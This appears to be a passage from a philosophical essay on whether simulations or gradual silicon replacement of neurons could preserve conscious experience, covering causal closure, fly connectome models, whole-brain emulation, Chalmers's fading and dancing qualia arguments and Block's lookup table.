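McLean's evidence that neural firing isn't causally closed comes mainly from Godfrey-Smith and from Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. The best worked-out example is ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells. A programmer might assume that ATP only keeps neurons running, as electricity keeps a computer running, and leave it out. But in a passage that McLean quotes, Cao describes several other things it does:

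- Astrocytes, a type of glia, produce waves of calcium activity that spread by means of ATP and affect the activity of neurons.
- Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less likely to fire and seems to be the main cause of the growing need for sleep.
- Inside neurons, ATP is a source of another molecule, cyclic AMP, which can change how a neuron responds to its next input in less than a second.
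- Cyclic AMP also helps to control calcium stored inside the neuron, and this calcium can have a large and immediate effect on how well the neuron's synapses release neurotransmitter.

Some of these effects influence behaviour. Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology describes experiments in which fish swim without getting anywhere and eventually give up. Neurons in the hindbrain trigger this by releasing norepinephrine, which acts on astroglia instead of on other neurons. The astroglia then signal to neurons through ATP and adenosine, and the fish stops swimming. A simulation of only neurons and their synapses could not pass on this signal, so the simulated fish might never give up.

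McLean considers using the average concentration of ATP and ignoring fluctuations, but doubts that the description would then be closed, because ATP can affect firing in so many ways. If we instead simulated the concentration at every point in the brain, we would also have to simulate temperature, electric fields and ion channels, because the movement of ATP depends on them, and each of them depends on other things. To make the description closed, we would have to add so many variables that it would no longer be simple.

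Cao draws a broader conclusion about multiple realizability, the functionalist idea that different materials can produce the same mental state. Cao regards it as an empirical bet, and a worse one than it seemed to Putnam in the 1960s, because a thing's function limits what it can be made of. For example, a bicycle chain made of Swiss cheese wouldn't work. In the brain, the same molecules and cells often carry out several functions at once, so a substitute would have to perform all of them together. Speed also matters, because a thought that arrives too late can't guide an action. Cao adds that simulating even less than a millisecond of a single interaction between two proteins takes an enormous amount of computation.

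Cao claims that few things other than a brain could have a brain's organisation, but doesn't deny that two systems with the same organisation would have the same mental states. Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, since these require fewer of the brain's functions.

Godfrey-Smith is a functionalist of a similar kind. He says that any system has both coarse and fine functional properties, and that philosophers have usually assumed the coarse ones are what matter. A robot could really perceive, learn and decide, because these are coarse categories, but it would lack the many small processes that link thinking to metabolism in a living brain. Nitric oxide, for example, spreads between neurons, glia and blood vessels, and affects how synapses change. A neuron's activity also alters it slightly, so it responds differently when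 the same stimulus comes again, and the brain can use these changes to adapt. Engineers design computers to avoid such changes unless a program requires them.

He concludes that we have no reason to think an ordinary computer could have experiences relevantly like ours, but deliberately stops short of saying it could have none. Experiences can also be classified more or less finely, since being in pain is a broader category than having a particular kind of pain. His argument shows that brains and computers differ a great deal in function, but not which differences affect experience. If a programmer can write in a change that neurons undergo automatically, we need a further reason to think that experience depends on how the change comes about.

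Brains could compute even though they lack a clean division between software and hardware. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) summarises a paper that accepts this lack of division but argues that brains do compute, in a way that mixes discrete and continuous processes and depends on their limited energy supply.

### When a missing detail matters

One reader of McLean's essay replied that almost nothing is causally closed. A wiring problem affected how the reader's laptop behaved, yet nobody would include the wiring in an abstract model of a laptop. McLean agrees that closure comes in degrees, and claims only that the brain is less closed than people tend to think. Another reader suggested that a description with 99.9% closure would surely capture what matters to consciousness, and that one with 95% probably would.

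These percentages mean little unless we specify what the description has to predict and how far ahead. A model that predicts 95% of spikes over the next millisecond may predict the next minute badly. Another model may get most individual spikes wrong but correctly predict which muscle will move. Because brains are noisy, a coarse description can at best get the probabilities of spikes right.

A different reader thought that leaving out ATP might just remove a source of error. Perhaps ATP alters a few spikes here and there, while the brain has enough redundancy to compute the same thing anyway. This could be true of some of ATP's effects and false of others. A simulation can safely replace a detail with random numbers if, once we know the present state at the coarse level, the past tells us nothing more about what will happen next:

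P(next state | present state, past states) = P(next state | present state).

Suppose a certain input makes a neuron fire 60% of the time when there is little adenosine nearby and 40% of the time when there is a lot, and that both conditions are equally common. A model without adenosine could make the neuron fire 50% of the time. If the adenosine level varies randomly from one input to the next, this model gives every sequence of spikes exactly the right probability. But if the level stays the same for hours, the model's probabilities are wrong. It implies the neuron has about a 3% chance of firing at least 60 times in response to the next 100 inputs, but the true figure is about 27%.

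Real adenosine is more like the second case, since it builds up while people are awake. The brain of someone who has been up for 20 hours differs from that of someone who has just woken up, even if the same neurons are firing in both. So a simulation can't treat adenosine as noise. But in the example, adding one variable for whether the level is high or low would make the model exactly right, without tracking individual molecules. The fish that give up could be similar. If what matters is roughly how much futile swimming the fish has done lately, a simulation might need only one slowly changing number for each group of astroglia.

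McLean admits that the case for any particular mechanism is weak, but argues that there are so many candidates that at least one probably matters. If there were 20 mechanisms and each had an independent 10% chance of mattering, the chance that at least one did would be about 88%. This is a strong argument against simulating only spikes. But on the same assumptions, only about two mechanisms would matter on average, and the chance that more than five did would be about 1%. A simulation could include a few extra mechanisms. Another reader pointed out that to refute the practical claim, McLean also needs to show that including the important ones would take too many resources.

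McLean answers that each addition makes further additions necessary. This is plausible if the simulation has to predict the exact path of every ATP molecule. It is much less plausible if the simulation needs only the average concentration in a small region, because averages are often predictable when individual molecules aren't. Nobody has shown whether averages like these are enough for a whole brain, and ATP's many roles don't settle the question.

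The strongest objection came from a reader who accepted that a practical computer probably couldn't perfectly replicate the working of a particular brain, but pointed out that this is an "enormously different" claim from saying that it couldn't run a conscious simulation at all. McLean promised to edit the essay to make clear that it was only about having the *same* experience. If a simulation without ATP were never sleepy, it wouldn't have the original person's experience late in the evening, but it might still experience being wide awake.

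### What a fly's wiring can predict

Researchers can test how much a coarse description of a brain leaves out by building a simulation from it and comparing the simulation with a real animal. The fruit fly is currently the best subject, because researchers have mapped its complete connectome and can switch individual types of neuron on and off.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of a fly's brain, using the same simple equations for each. A neuron's voltage rose or fell when the neuron received spikes, leaked back towards −52 millivolts, and triggered a spike if it reached −45. The connectome determined how strongly each neuron affected the others, and its neurotransmitter, as predicted by an algorithm, determined whether it excited or inhibited them. The researchers chose one value themselves,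 the strength per synapse, and took the others from earlier work.

They then used the model to predict which neurons would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. To test the predictions, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, but four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting that none would move the proboscis would have been right for 87%. It is more informative that the model found 10 of the 14 types that worked, with only one false alarm.

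Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91% were correct, or 84% without the proboscis experiment. One of the surprising predictions was that a group of taste neurons that researchers had linked to attraction would discourage feeding, and experiments confirmed it. The wiring was essential. When the researchers shuffled the strengths of the connections, sugar activated the main feeding motor neuron in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 when the wiring was correct.

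The model's mistakes help to show what it lacks. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own does nothing, because there is no activity to inhibit. This probably explains why the model failed to predict that one inhibitory cell type would trigger feeding. Another cell type that the model got wrong seems to rely on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues also omitted electrical connections and differences in the shapes of neurons, and they didn't expect the predicted firing rates to be accurate. Most functionalists would care that the simulated brain, unlike a real one, has no spontaneous activity, even if it predicts proboscis movements well.

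Minnick and colleagues used the same neuron equations and values for their larger model, which has 172,433 neurons, and tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour. Seven passed every test set in advance. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input. The researchers also put the model in a simulated body to search for sources of odour, and it reached 95% of them. A version with rewired connections, but the same number per neuron, reached 18%. When the researchers replayed the original model's leg commands with its senses turned off, it reached only 2%, so it needed sensory feedback as well as the right wiring.

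The model could navigate even though it didn't match the inside of a fly's brain very well. In living flies, an odour activates 5–10% of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about smells. In the model, it activated 68%, almost regardless of the odour. The researchers had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength to get a realistic response. One important cell that inhibits Kenyon cells in real flies excited them in the model, because the algorithm had predicted the wrong neurotransmitter.

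A model's good performance may come from the modellers' choices as well as from the wiring. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) compared a model of the fly's smell-learning circuit with versions in which some of the wiring was shuffled. A connectome doesn't record how excitable neurons are or how quickly synapses change, so modellers choose values for these, often adjusting them until the model with the real wiring works. With values chosen this way, the model with the real connections from the Kenyon cells remembered odours better than a shuffled version, by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Liu allowed only values consistent with measurements from flies, the shuffled version did better by the same amount. With the mix of active cells that brain imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring didn't learn at all. Real flies do learn, so the model must be missing something. Some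 other results depended less on the chosen values. For example, the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing needed its real wiring whatever values Liu chose.

In the fly's visual system, the exact wiring may matter less than some of its general features. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compared the real connectome with random ones that had the same total wiring length and the same mix of long and short connections. The random ones were consistently less accurate, but only slightly.

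How many details a model needs also depends on what we want it to do. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest sets of neurons that could perform a task in simulations of the fly's nervous system. A circuit of 148 neurons was enough to produce a walking rhythm, and removing any one of three particular neurons stopped the circuit from working. But this circuit reportedly no longer changes its rhythm when the stimulus changes, as the full model does. When the researchers changed the task, they needed a different set of neurons. The best sets they found for two tasks had 155 and 149 neurons, and of the 11 neurons the search could choose between, the sets had only three in common. When the researchers tolerated larger errors, they also found more than one small circuit that worked.

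Mahdavi and colleagues could run this search because they had a score for walking. There is no comparable score for experience, so nobody can search for the smallest set of neurons that preserves it. All of these studies measured or simulated neural activity, movement, vision or learning, and none measured experience. The studies support the view that a coarse description can predict some important facts about what a brain does, but they can't show that it captures everything a functionalist thinks experience depends on.

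Research on the worm *C. elegans* suggests that wiring alone is not enough. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome since 1986. But Shiu and colleagues cite recordings in which the wiring poorly predicted how activity spreads between neurons, apparently because some signals bypass synapses. Some researchers have responded by adding detail. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm, a model that divides each neuron into many electrical compartments and connects the nervous system to a three-dimensional body.

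### Emulating whole brains

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for copying whole brains that listed eleven possible levels of detail. The coarsest level treats the brain as a set of computational modules. The next two describe connected regions and populations of neurons. Level 4 describes individual spiking neurons, level 5 adds more of their electrical properties and level 6 adds their metabolism. The finer levels describe proteins, then individual molecules and finally quantum behaviour. Most participants in the workshop that led to the roadmap thought something between levels 4 and 6 would be necessary.

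The roadmap also ranked degrees of success. A project could begin with a list of the brain's parts and a complete scan, then produce an emulation with typical brain activity. A better emulation would have the full range of abilities typical of the species, and a still better one would behave like a particular individual. The most ambitious goals included reproducing that individual's subjective experience, so the roadmap treated matching someone's behaviour and matching their experience as separate achievements.

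Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopt Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation in this narrower sense matches the brain's outputs, perhaps by quite different means, while an emulation also has the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which would probably make something up if you asked about a childhood event the diary didn't mention. An emulation would use the person's actual memory of the event, or say that it had none.

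They rate emulations on separate scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, the detail within each neuron and the treatment of neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. An emulation can do well on some scales and badly on others, and no existing model does well on all of them. They also set minimum requirements for counting as an emulation, but warn that a model could meet them and still be inaccurate.

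According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it remains "unresolved" which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Modellers often leave details out because they are hard to measure, not because anyone has shown they don't matter. Electron microscopes can reveal synapses but show little about which receptors and ion channels a neuron has. Recording activity is harder still, and as of 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped by then was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, roughly 0.2% of the whole brain. Modellers of larger parts of the mouse brain have to guess at most of the connections.

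Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and flies. Researchers would collect as much detail as they could about the structure, molecules and activity of the same individual animals, then find out which details a model needs. They would test each model's predictions of neural activity, its behaviour in a body and its response to disturbance. This could show whether a level of description is close to causally closed. The report sets consciousness aside, and these tests would reveal which details matter to experience only if every such detail also affects neural activity or behaviour.

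## Replacing neurons with imperfect substitutes

Chalmers bases his claim that experience is an organizational invariant mainly on two arguments about replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, an idea that goes back at least to a 1980 article by Zenon Pylyshyn. The arguments concern qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. They assume that each chip does exactly what the neuron did, so we also need to ask how much of the reasoning still holds if each chip only approximates its neuron.

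### Fading qualia

Imagine that Chalmers is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, surrounded by shouting fans and watching players in bright red and yellow. Robot, a silicon functional isomorph of Chalmers, is in the same situation. Surgeons could in principle turn Chalmers into a copy of Robot one neuron at a time. The first chip would need tiny devices to convert electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back again. Neighbouring chips could communicate digitally, and in the end no biological mechanism would play an essential part. The argument runs as follows:

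1. Suppose that Robot has no experience.
2. There is a series of systems from Chalmers to Robot, each with one more chip than the last and all with the same organisation.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either stops suddenly or fades away.
4. It doesn't stop suddenly, because then replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could extinguish a whole field of vivid experience.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series is conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything he experiences.
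6. It is very implausible that there could be such a person.
7. So Robot probably has experience after all.

Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe. Joe may see only a tepid pink, hear a distant rumble and feel a slight twinge. But he has the same organisation as Chalmers, so he raves about the bright red uniforms and complains about the noise and his headache. Experience can fade in ordinary life, for example when we fall asleep, but then our abilities fade too. Some blind people with brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers sets these cases aside because the damage also impairs the patients' reasoning, while Joe reasons as well as anyone.

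Searle imagined the replacement differently. The patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. In this version, the patient has true beliefs about his experience but can't control what he says. Chalmers replies that these beliefs have nowhere to be in the brain, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips are supporting the patient's horror.

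Chalmers accepts that experience could fade by degrees and objects only to what this would imply about Joe. His argument therefore avoids the fallacy of concluding that one grain of sand is a heap because removing a single grain never turns a heap into something else. He also grants that Joe is logically possible, and argues only that nobody like Joe is likely to exist given the actual laws of nature.

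### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where Chalmers sees red. The people in the middle of the series would then see intermediate colours, and they needn't be wrong about how vivid or varied their experience is. Chalmers therefore uses a different thought experiment:

1. Suppose that Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red.
2. Divide the replacement into ten stages, each covering a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to connect them, so at least one stage makes a difference that a person could notice.
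3. Surgeons could install the silicon circuit for that stage as a backup, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control.
4. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience, perhaps from red to blue.
5. The person's organisation would carry on just as it would have without the flip, so they wouldn't notice anything, even if they stared at an apple while the colours danced back and forth.
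6. It is extremely implausible that anyone could miss such a change.
7. So Robot probably sees red.

The fraction doesn't have to be a tenth, but it can't be too large. If the switch replaced half the brain, we might say that it created a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. But small stages leave a gap in the argument. Ten unnoticeable steps could lead from dark red to a slightly darker red, so Chalmers can't rule out such a slight difference between isomorphs. He also can't rule out changes at the edge of vision, where nobody is paying attention. He thinks it would be odd if experience depended on the material only in these minor ways, but it wouldn't trouble him much.

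Chalmers originally thought this argument was stronger than the one about Joe, but he has since changed his mind, as Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*.

### Whether a chip could match a neuron

Searle also suggested that the chips might slowly paralyse the patient. Chalmers answers that if the chips don't duplicate the brain's organisation, his principle that experience is an organizational invariant "does not even come into play". He says the same about the possibility that neurons do something no chip could compute. The principle is that *if* two systems have the same organisation, they have the same experience, so it could be true even if nothing but a brain ever had a brain's organisation. In that case, though, we couldn't use it to infer anything about the experience of any simulation we could build.

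Engineers have reproduced some of what neurons do. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a 1991 circuit by Mahowald and Douglas that responds to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the neocortex. More recently, researchers connected an artificial synapse to living cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine changed the strength of the connection. But a neuron responds to much more than injected current. The same paper quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who thinks that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would be "something more like a duplicate", very different from the electronics that Chalmers imagines.

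Much of the difficulty comes from inputs and outputs that aren't spikes. Block mentions neurotransmitters that seep slowly into the fluid between cells, and direct connections through which many kinds of molecule pass from one neuron to another. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel add that a neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels with different chemical sensitivities, and that many changes build up inside a cell without immediately making it fire. They conclude that probably only another biological neuron could do all this precisely enough.

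Fekete and Edelman (2012), in *The (lack of) mental life of some machines*, argue that a digital computer simulating a network of neurons corresponds to the network only partly, and can't have some of the essential properties of either neurons or experience. They think that if any machines can be conscious, they will be ones whose states change continuously, not digital computers. On their view, a more precise digital program would not make the computer conscious.

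Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in a different material is confused. We can always describe a neuron's timing more finely, so he thinks two systems can only be functionally similar to some degree.

Chalmers could avoid this problem by specifying how closely the chips must match the neurons. If experience doesn't depend on timing differences smaller than, say, a tenth of a millisecond, chips could differ from neurons by less than that and still be exact in every respect that matters. But he would have to show that experience doesn't depend on those differences, and he can't do that with replacement arguments that assume function stays the same.

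Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that neuron replacement would probably fail, but they don't infer that only brains like ours can be conscious. An alien with quite different chemistry might have experiences quite different from ours.

### Extending the arguments to close substitutes

Suppose that each chip slightly weakens the signals that carry information about colour. Halfway through the replacement, the patient sees pink and says so. This isn't absurd, because as his experience faded, his abilities and judgments changed with it, as they do when someone falls asleep. It also isn't absurd if flipping a switch makes an apple look blue and the patient shouts in surprise, because he has noticed the change. The absurdities that Chalmers relies on arise only if function stays the same while experience changes.

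There is a natural way to extend his reasoning, although he doesn't give this argument himself:

1. A small difference in function leaves room for only a small difference in what people judge about their experience.
2. Rational people who are paying attention judge their experience roughly correctly.
3. So a small difference in function makes at most a small difference to experience.

If we could measure changes in experience and changes in judgment on the same scale, we could write this as

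ΔE ≤ ΔJ + t,

where ΔE is the change in experience, ΔJ is the change in the person's judgments about it, and t is the largest change that an attentive person could miss. With perfect chips, ΔJ is zero, so experience can change by at most t. That is the gap Chalmers already accepts between two nearly identical shades of dark red. With slightly imperfect chips, ΔJ is a little above zero, so the limit is a little higher. On this view, a close substitute is only slightly worse than a perfect one.

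ΔJ has to measure changes in what people are disposed to judge, not in what they happen to be thinking. One wrong spike might eventually lead you to think about lunch instead of the game, but that could have happened anyway. ΔJ should depend on whether you could still tell the same shades apart and would still describe the uniforms the same way if asked.

Chalmers's argument that experience wouldn't suddenly vanish gives the extension some support. He says that in all known fundamental laws, one quantity depends continuously on another, and that combining continuous laws never produces a sudden jump. If experience obeys laws of this kind, we can make an error's effect on experience as small as we like by making the error small enough.

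However, that size might be tiny. Mogensen discusses an example by Sebastián and Martínez in which the vividness of experience, H, changes at the rate

LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L depends on the number of active neurons. If L is 0, a vivid experience settles at H = 1. As L falls to −0.25, H falls only to about 0.71. But if L falls even slightly further, H goes all the way to zero. Mogensen objects that H still passes through every value on the way down, and that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think experience follows such an equation. That is a fair reply on Chalmers's behalf, since he needs only the intermediate values. It is less comforting for someone building a simulation, who needs to know how far the simulation is from the edge.

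The rat cortex model that Nolte and colleagues studied had an edge like this at a certain calcium concentration. A small error in every chip could push a brain over such an edge, which would drastically change the activity of the whole network and presumably the person's judgments too. So the extension's first premise is plausible only if "a small difference in function" means a small difference in how the whole brain works, which a small error in each part doesn't guarantee.

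Chalmers also points out that the molecules in our neurons constantly move around and get replaced while the neurons go on doing the same jobs. If qualia depended on such details, they might be changing right now, and he sees no principled reason why a switch to silicon should matter if these changes don't. His argument concerns changes that preserve function, but neurons' functions also drift a little as synapses strengthen, weaken and fail. If functional changes that small could turn an experience of red into one of blue, we would expect this to happen to us all the time, but nobody reports anything like it.

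Like the differences between people's brains, this is evidence only about errors of a size and kind that neurons already show. It also assumes that we would notice a large change in our experience, so it can't support that assumption.

### Errors that add up

Even tiny effects from each replacement could add up, because a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. If each chip shifted a person's colour experience by a billionth of the smallest noticeable difference, always in the same direction, the total shift would be 100 noticeable differences. If the shifts were in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, like random errors at synapses, and the total would typically be about 0.0003 of a noticeable difference.

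Godfrey-Smith thinks that small differences will accumulate during the replacement, so that experience changes "first a little, then a lot." When Godfrey-Smith gave this argument in a talk, Chalmers responded with the noise argument. Godfrey-Smith answers that the noise argument compares the two systems on only one operation at a time. He argues that slight differences between a brain and its substitute will compound because neurons change as they work.

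That seems right, but the same is true of identical twins, who don't stop having experiences as their brains become less alike. Godfrey-Smith's own example suggests that experience changes by degrees. He says that if a process underlying some experience lasts a millisecond longer in the copy, the experience differs too, but only very slightly.

The accumulation of small changes is a bigger problem for some conclusions than for others. Suppose that when the surgeons have finished, the patient still sorts hundreds of shades correctly and describes them much as before. If rational people are roughly right about their present experience, the patient's colour experience must still be rich and varied, however many chips there are. This reasoning compares the patient's judgments only with their present experience, so it doesn't depend on a long series of small changes. But it doesn't show that red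 looks the same as it did, because the way all the colours look could drift slowly while the patient's judgments about them stayed accurate.

A reader of Mogensen's forum post *How to resist the fading qualia argument* reasonably suggested that artificial neurons could preserve consciousness as long as their errors don't accumulate so much that the result no longer resembles a plausible state of a plausible conscious brain.

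### When judgment changes too

If the chips replacing a patient's neurons work perfectly, the patient's judgments stay the same, so any change in experience would have to occur without a change in judgment. Imperfect chips can change both, which makes it hard to tell what the patient's reports indicate about their experience.

If the patient says that colours look duller, the report may be accurate, or the chips may have affected only the circuits that judge or describe colours and left the experience unchanged. A mistaken judgment could also alter the experience. For example, someone who wrongly decides their vision is failing may become anxious and attend to things differently.

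The most worrying possibility is that faulty chips dull the patient's experience and also make the patient less able to notice the change. The patient would then resemble people with brain damage who don't realise they are blind. Chalmers can set such cases aside because Joe has no such impairment, but we can't assume the same of a patient with faulty chips. Before relying on the patient's reports, we would need to test whether the patient can still reason, remember and make comparisons normally.

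Randomness could also make it harder to interpret the result of flipping a switch between a neural circuit and its silicon copy. Aides points out in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* that if brains are random, the two may drift into different states even though both work correctly. Switching rapidly between them could then produce signals that neither would produce alone, just as a video that alternates between frames of two similar films might flicker, and the patient might notice that something was wrong.

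That would contradict Chalmers's claim that the patient can't notice anything, but it wouldn't show that silicon produces different experiences. We could test this by switching between the patient's own circuit and a biological copy of it. If the patient noticed just as much flicker, the cause would be the difference in the circuits' states, not their material.

### How well people know their own experience

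The arguments about perfect and imperfect chips both assume that people can tell what their experience is like. Schwitzgebel doubts that we are so good at this. Some people say they constantly experience a wide, detailed visual field along with sounds and the feeling of their shoes. Others say they experience only the few things they are attending to. Schwitzgebel thinks they really disagree about what experience is like, and that their experiences probably don't differ that much. If so, many people with ordinary brains are badly wrong about their own experience.

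He and David Udell also object that the argument may not persuade the people it is meant for, those who doubt that silicon can be conscious. These doubters already think that Robot would sincerely, or apparently sincerely, report vivid experiences and be wrong. The chips in Joe's brain send the rest of it the same signals that the neurons would have sent, so whatever part of his brain checks on his experience will find nothing wrong, whether or not the experience has faded. The doubters therefore have no obvious reason to trust Joe's reports more than Robot's.

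Chalmers doesn't treat Joe's reports as evidence, though. He argues that a conscious, rational person couldn't plausibly be so wrong. He thinks Robot's case is different because Robot, if it has no experience, isn't a person who could be wrong in the same way. Schwitzgebel's ordinary examples also mostly concern things outside our attention, and it would be a much stranger mistake to look straight at a red shirt, see pink, and believe you are seeing red. But if chips don't support experience, we should expect Joe to make this mistake. Block adds that it begs the question to call Joe healthy just because his organisation is normal, since his introspection is failing completely.

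Schwitzgebel and Block think t in the inequality may be large. If so, experiences could differ greatly even when function and judgment match perfectly, and making a simulation more accurate wouldn't remove the differences.

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) raise a different objection to the switch in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*. They distinguish a change of experience from an experience of change. In their example, CarboBob, the patient with his original visual cortex, sees a red apple, and SiliBob, the patient with the silicon version, sees a blue one. Flipping the switch from neurons to silicon changes the experience from red to blue, but it doesn't follow that SiliBob experiences a change.

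To notice the change, SiliBob would have to compare the blue apple with a memory of the red one. But remembering how something looked probably uses some of the same circuits as seeing it. If the silicon cortex makes apples look blue, it will also make SiliBob *remember* the apple as blue. So van Heuveln and colleagues think we should expect the patient not to notice.

Chalmers could say that SiliBob is still wrong, because the apple didn't look blue a moment ago. But that is a mistake about the past, and people often make those. The objection therefore weakens the argument about the switch considerably, though it doesn't explain the case of Joe, who is wrong about what he is experiencing now.

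If a simulated person used the same simulated circuits to remember red as to see it, they would say that red looks exactly as it did to the original brain, however it looked to them now. Their testimony would therefore be better evidence that they could still distinguish colours than that the colours looked the same.

### A reply from vagueness

Mogensen offers a way to deny that Robot is conscious without accepting that Joe is wrong about his experience. This requires assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the brain activity responsible for it has a certain holistic structure.

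On a biological theory, watching the game might be a particular pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it counts as *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze statue of anyone else.

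In the same way, Joe doesn't definitely have a faded experience. It is indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other. So he doesn't definitely see pink and think it is red. Something can still decline gradually along the series. There are many acceptable ways to draw a sharp line around "brain activity", and with each new chip, the pattern may count as brain activity under fewer of them.

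Anyone who thinks there must be a sharp line, even if we can't know where it is, has to accept that experience stops suddenly. Mogensen argues that this isn't so strange. If you write "yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter but the socks it describes don't get paler. The description disappears only when the words are no longer legible. Similarly, an experience might keep representing bright colours until the brain activity that carries it no longer counts as brain activity.

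The assumption about structure is necessary because the surgeons could replace the neurons in any order. Suppose they began with all the neurons that encode visual information. We might expect Joe to lose his visual experiences and keep the others. He would then be blind but insist that he could see. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes what he calls neural holism, on which the parts of the pattern that encode sounds or smells produce experiences only as parts of a brain-wide pattern that brings everything together. Since the whole pattern still includes visual information, Joe never has an experience with only the vision missing. He either has the whole experience or has none, or it is indeterminate whether he has it.

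Mogensen admits that both assumptions are controversial. Chalmers thinks consciousness can't be vague, but Mogensen replies that the term "brain activity" is clearly vague, so someone who identifies consciousness with brain activity has good reason to disagree. Chalmers would find it harder to reject holism, since he accepts a closely related view about experience. Others reject holism because they think local activity at the back of the brain can produce visual experience on its own. But such activity may not be available for a person to report, so their view casts doubt on Chalmers's assumption that people generally know what they are experiencing.

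Mogensen's reply works less well if the chips are imperfect. With perfect chips, only the material changes, so Mogensen can say that no other experience replaces the original. Imperfect chips also change the pattern of activity. Halfway through the replacement, the patient might have a slightly different pattern that still clearly counts as brain activity, and on the biological theory that could be a slightly different experience. More accurate chips would keep the pattern closer to the original, but they wouldn't make it count any more as brain activity.

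## The same behaviour from a different mechanism

When surgeons replace neurons one at a time, the brain keeps its pattern of connections. A simulation could instead replace a large part of the brain, or all of it, with something that produces the same outputs, and therefore the same behaviour, through quite different internal processes.

### Block's lookup table

Ned Block described the extreme case in 1981. In Pelczar's version, surgeons remove your brain and connect your body's nerves by radio to a computer that stores a vast number of spreadsheets. Each row lists a possible state of your sense organs, commands to your muscles and the number of the sheet to open next. At every moment, the computer finds the row that matches the signals from your senses, sends out its commands and opens the next sheet. Someone has filled in the sheets so that your body behaves exactly as it would have with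 your brain in control.

Having many sheets lets the computer's response depend on everything that has happened so far. With only one, it would always respond to the same input in the same way, so it could never learn. But the number of sheets grows exponentially with time. If your senses had only ten possible states and the computer updated ten times a second, there would be 10⁶⁰⁰ possible histories after one minute, each with its own sheet. Pelczar notes that building such a system would take more resources than the physical universe contains.

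Philosophers call a person with this kind of brain a Blockhead. Input-output functionalists think your Blockhead has a mind just like yours, while mainstream functionalists think it has no mind. Block himself thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. Chalmers cites such tables as a reason not to infer a mind from behaviour. He adds that even if the right behaviour guaranteed some sort of mind, two different minds could behave the same way.

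### Three machines with the same outputs

Kanai and Ma use their two-bit machine to show what a table lacks. They compare three ways of building it:

- The recurrent machine has one register for x and one for y, and overwrites both at every step.
- The unfolded machine has a separate component for each bit at each step: x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁ and so on. Each component gets its value once, from the input and the components for the previous step, and then never changes. Signals travel only forwards, so engineers would call it a feedforward machine.
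- The table lists the right output for every history of inputs.

For 200 steps, the unfolded machine needs 402 components, and the table needs entries for about 10⁶⁰ histories. The recurrent machine needs two registers however long it runs. All three give the same output for any sequence of inputs within those 200 steps.

We can tell the machines apart by interfering with y. Suppose both bits start at 0 and the input is always 1. Without interference, each machine repeatedly outputs 0, 0, 1, 1. If we hold the y register in the recurrent machine at 1, it outputs only 1s after the first output, because it copies y into x at every step.

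In the unfolded machine, setting y₀ to 1 fixes y only at the start. The machine then computes y₁, y₂ and the rest as usual, and its output becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. To keep the output at 1, we would have to interfere with a different component at every step. No single component represents y at every step, so changing one component can't have the same effect as holding the register.

The table has no y. We could label some of its entries "y", but changing them would change only the answers stored there, and wouldn't affect later steps as a change to y should. The exception would be a table built so that those entries worked like a register, which Kanai and Ma would count as a machine with the right organisation.

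The difference between the recurrent and unfolded machines is easy to overstate. Many programs write each new state to a different part of memory from the last. Such a program might also fail a strict reading of Kanai and Ma's test, because holding y at 1 would require interfering in more than one place. But experience seems unlikely to depend on how a programmer manages memory. A more plausible reason to care about unfolding is that no part of the unfolded machine ever affects its own future, whereas a program that reuses its memory has parts that do.

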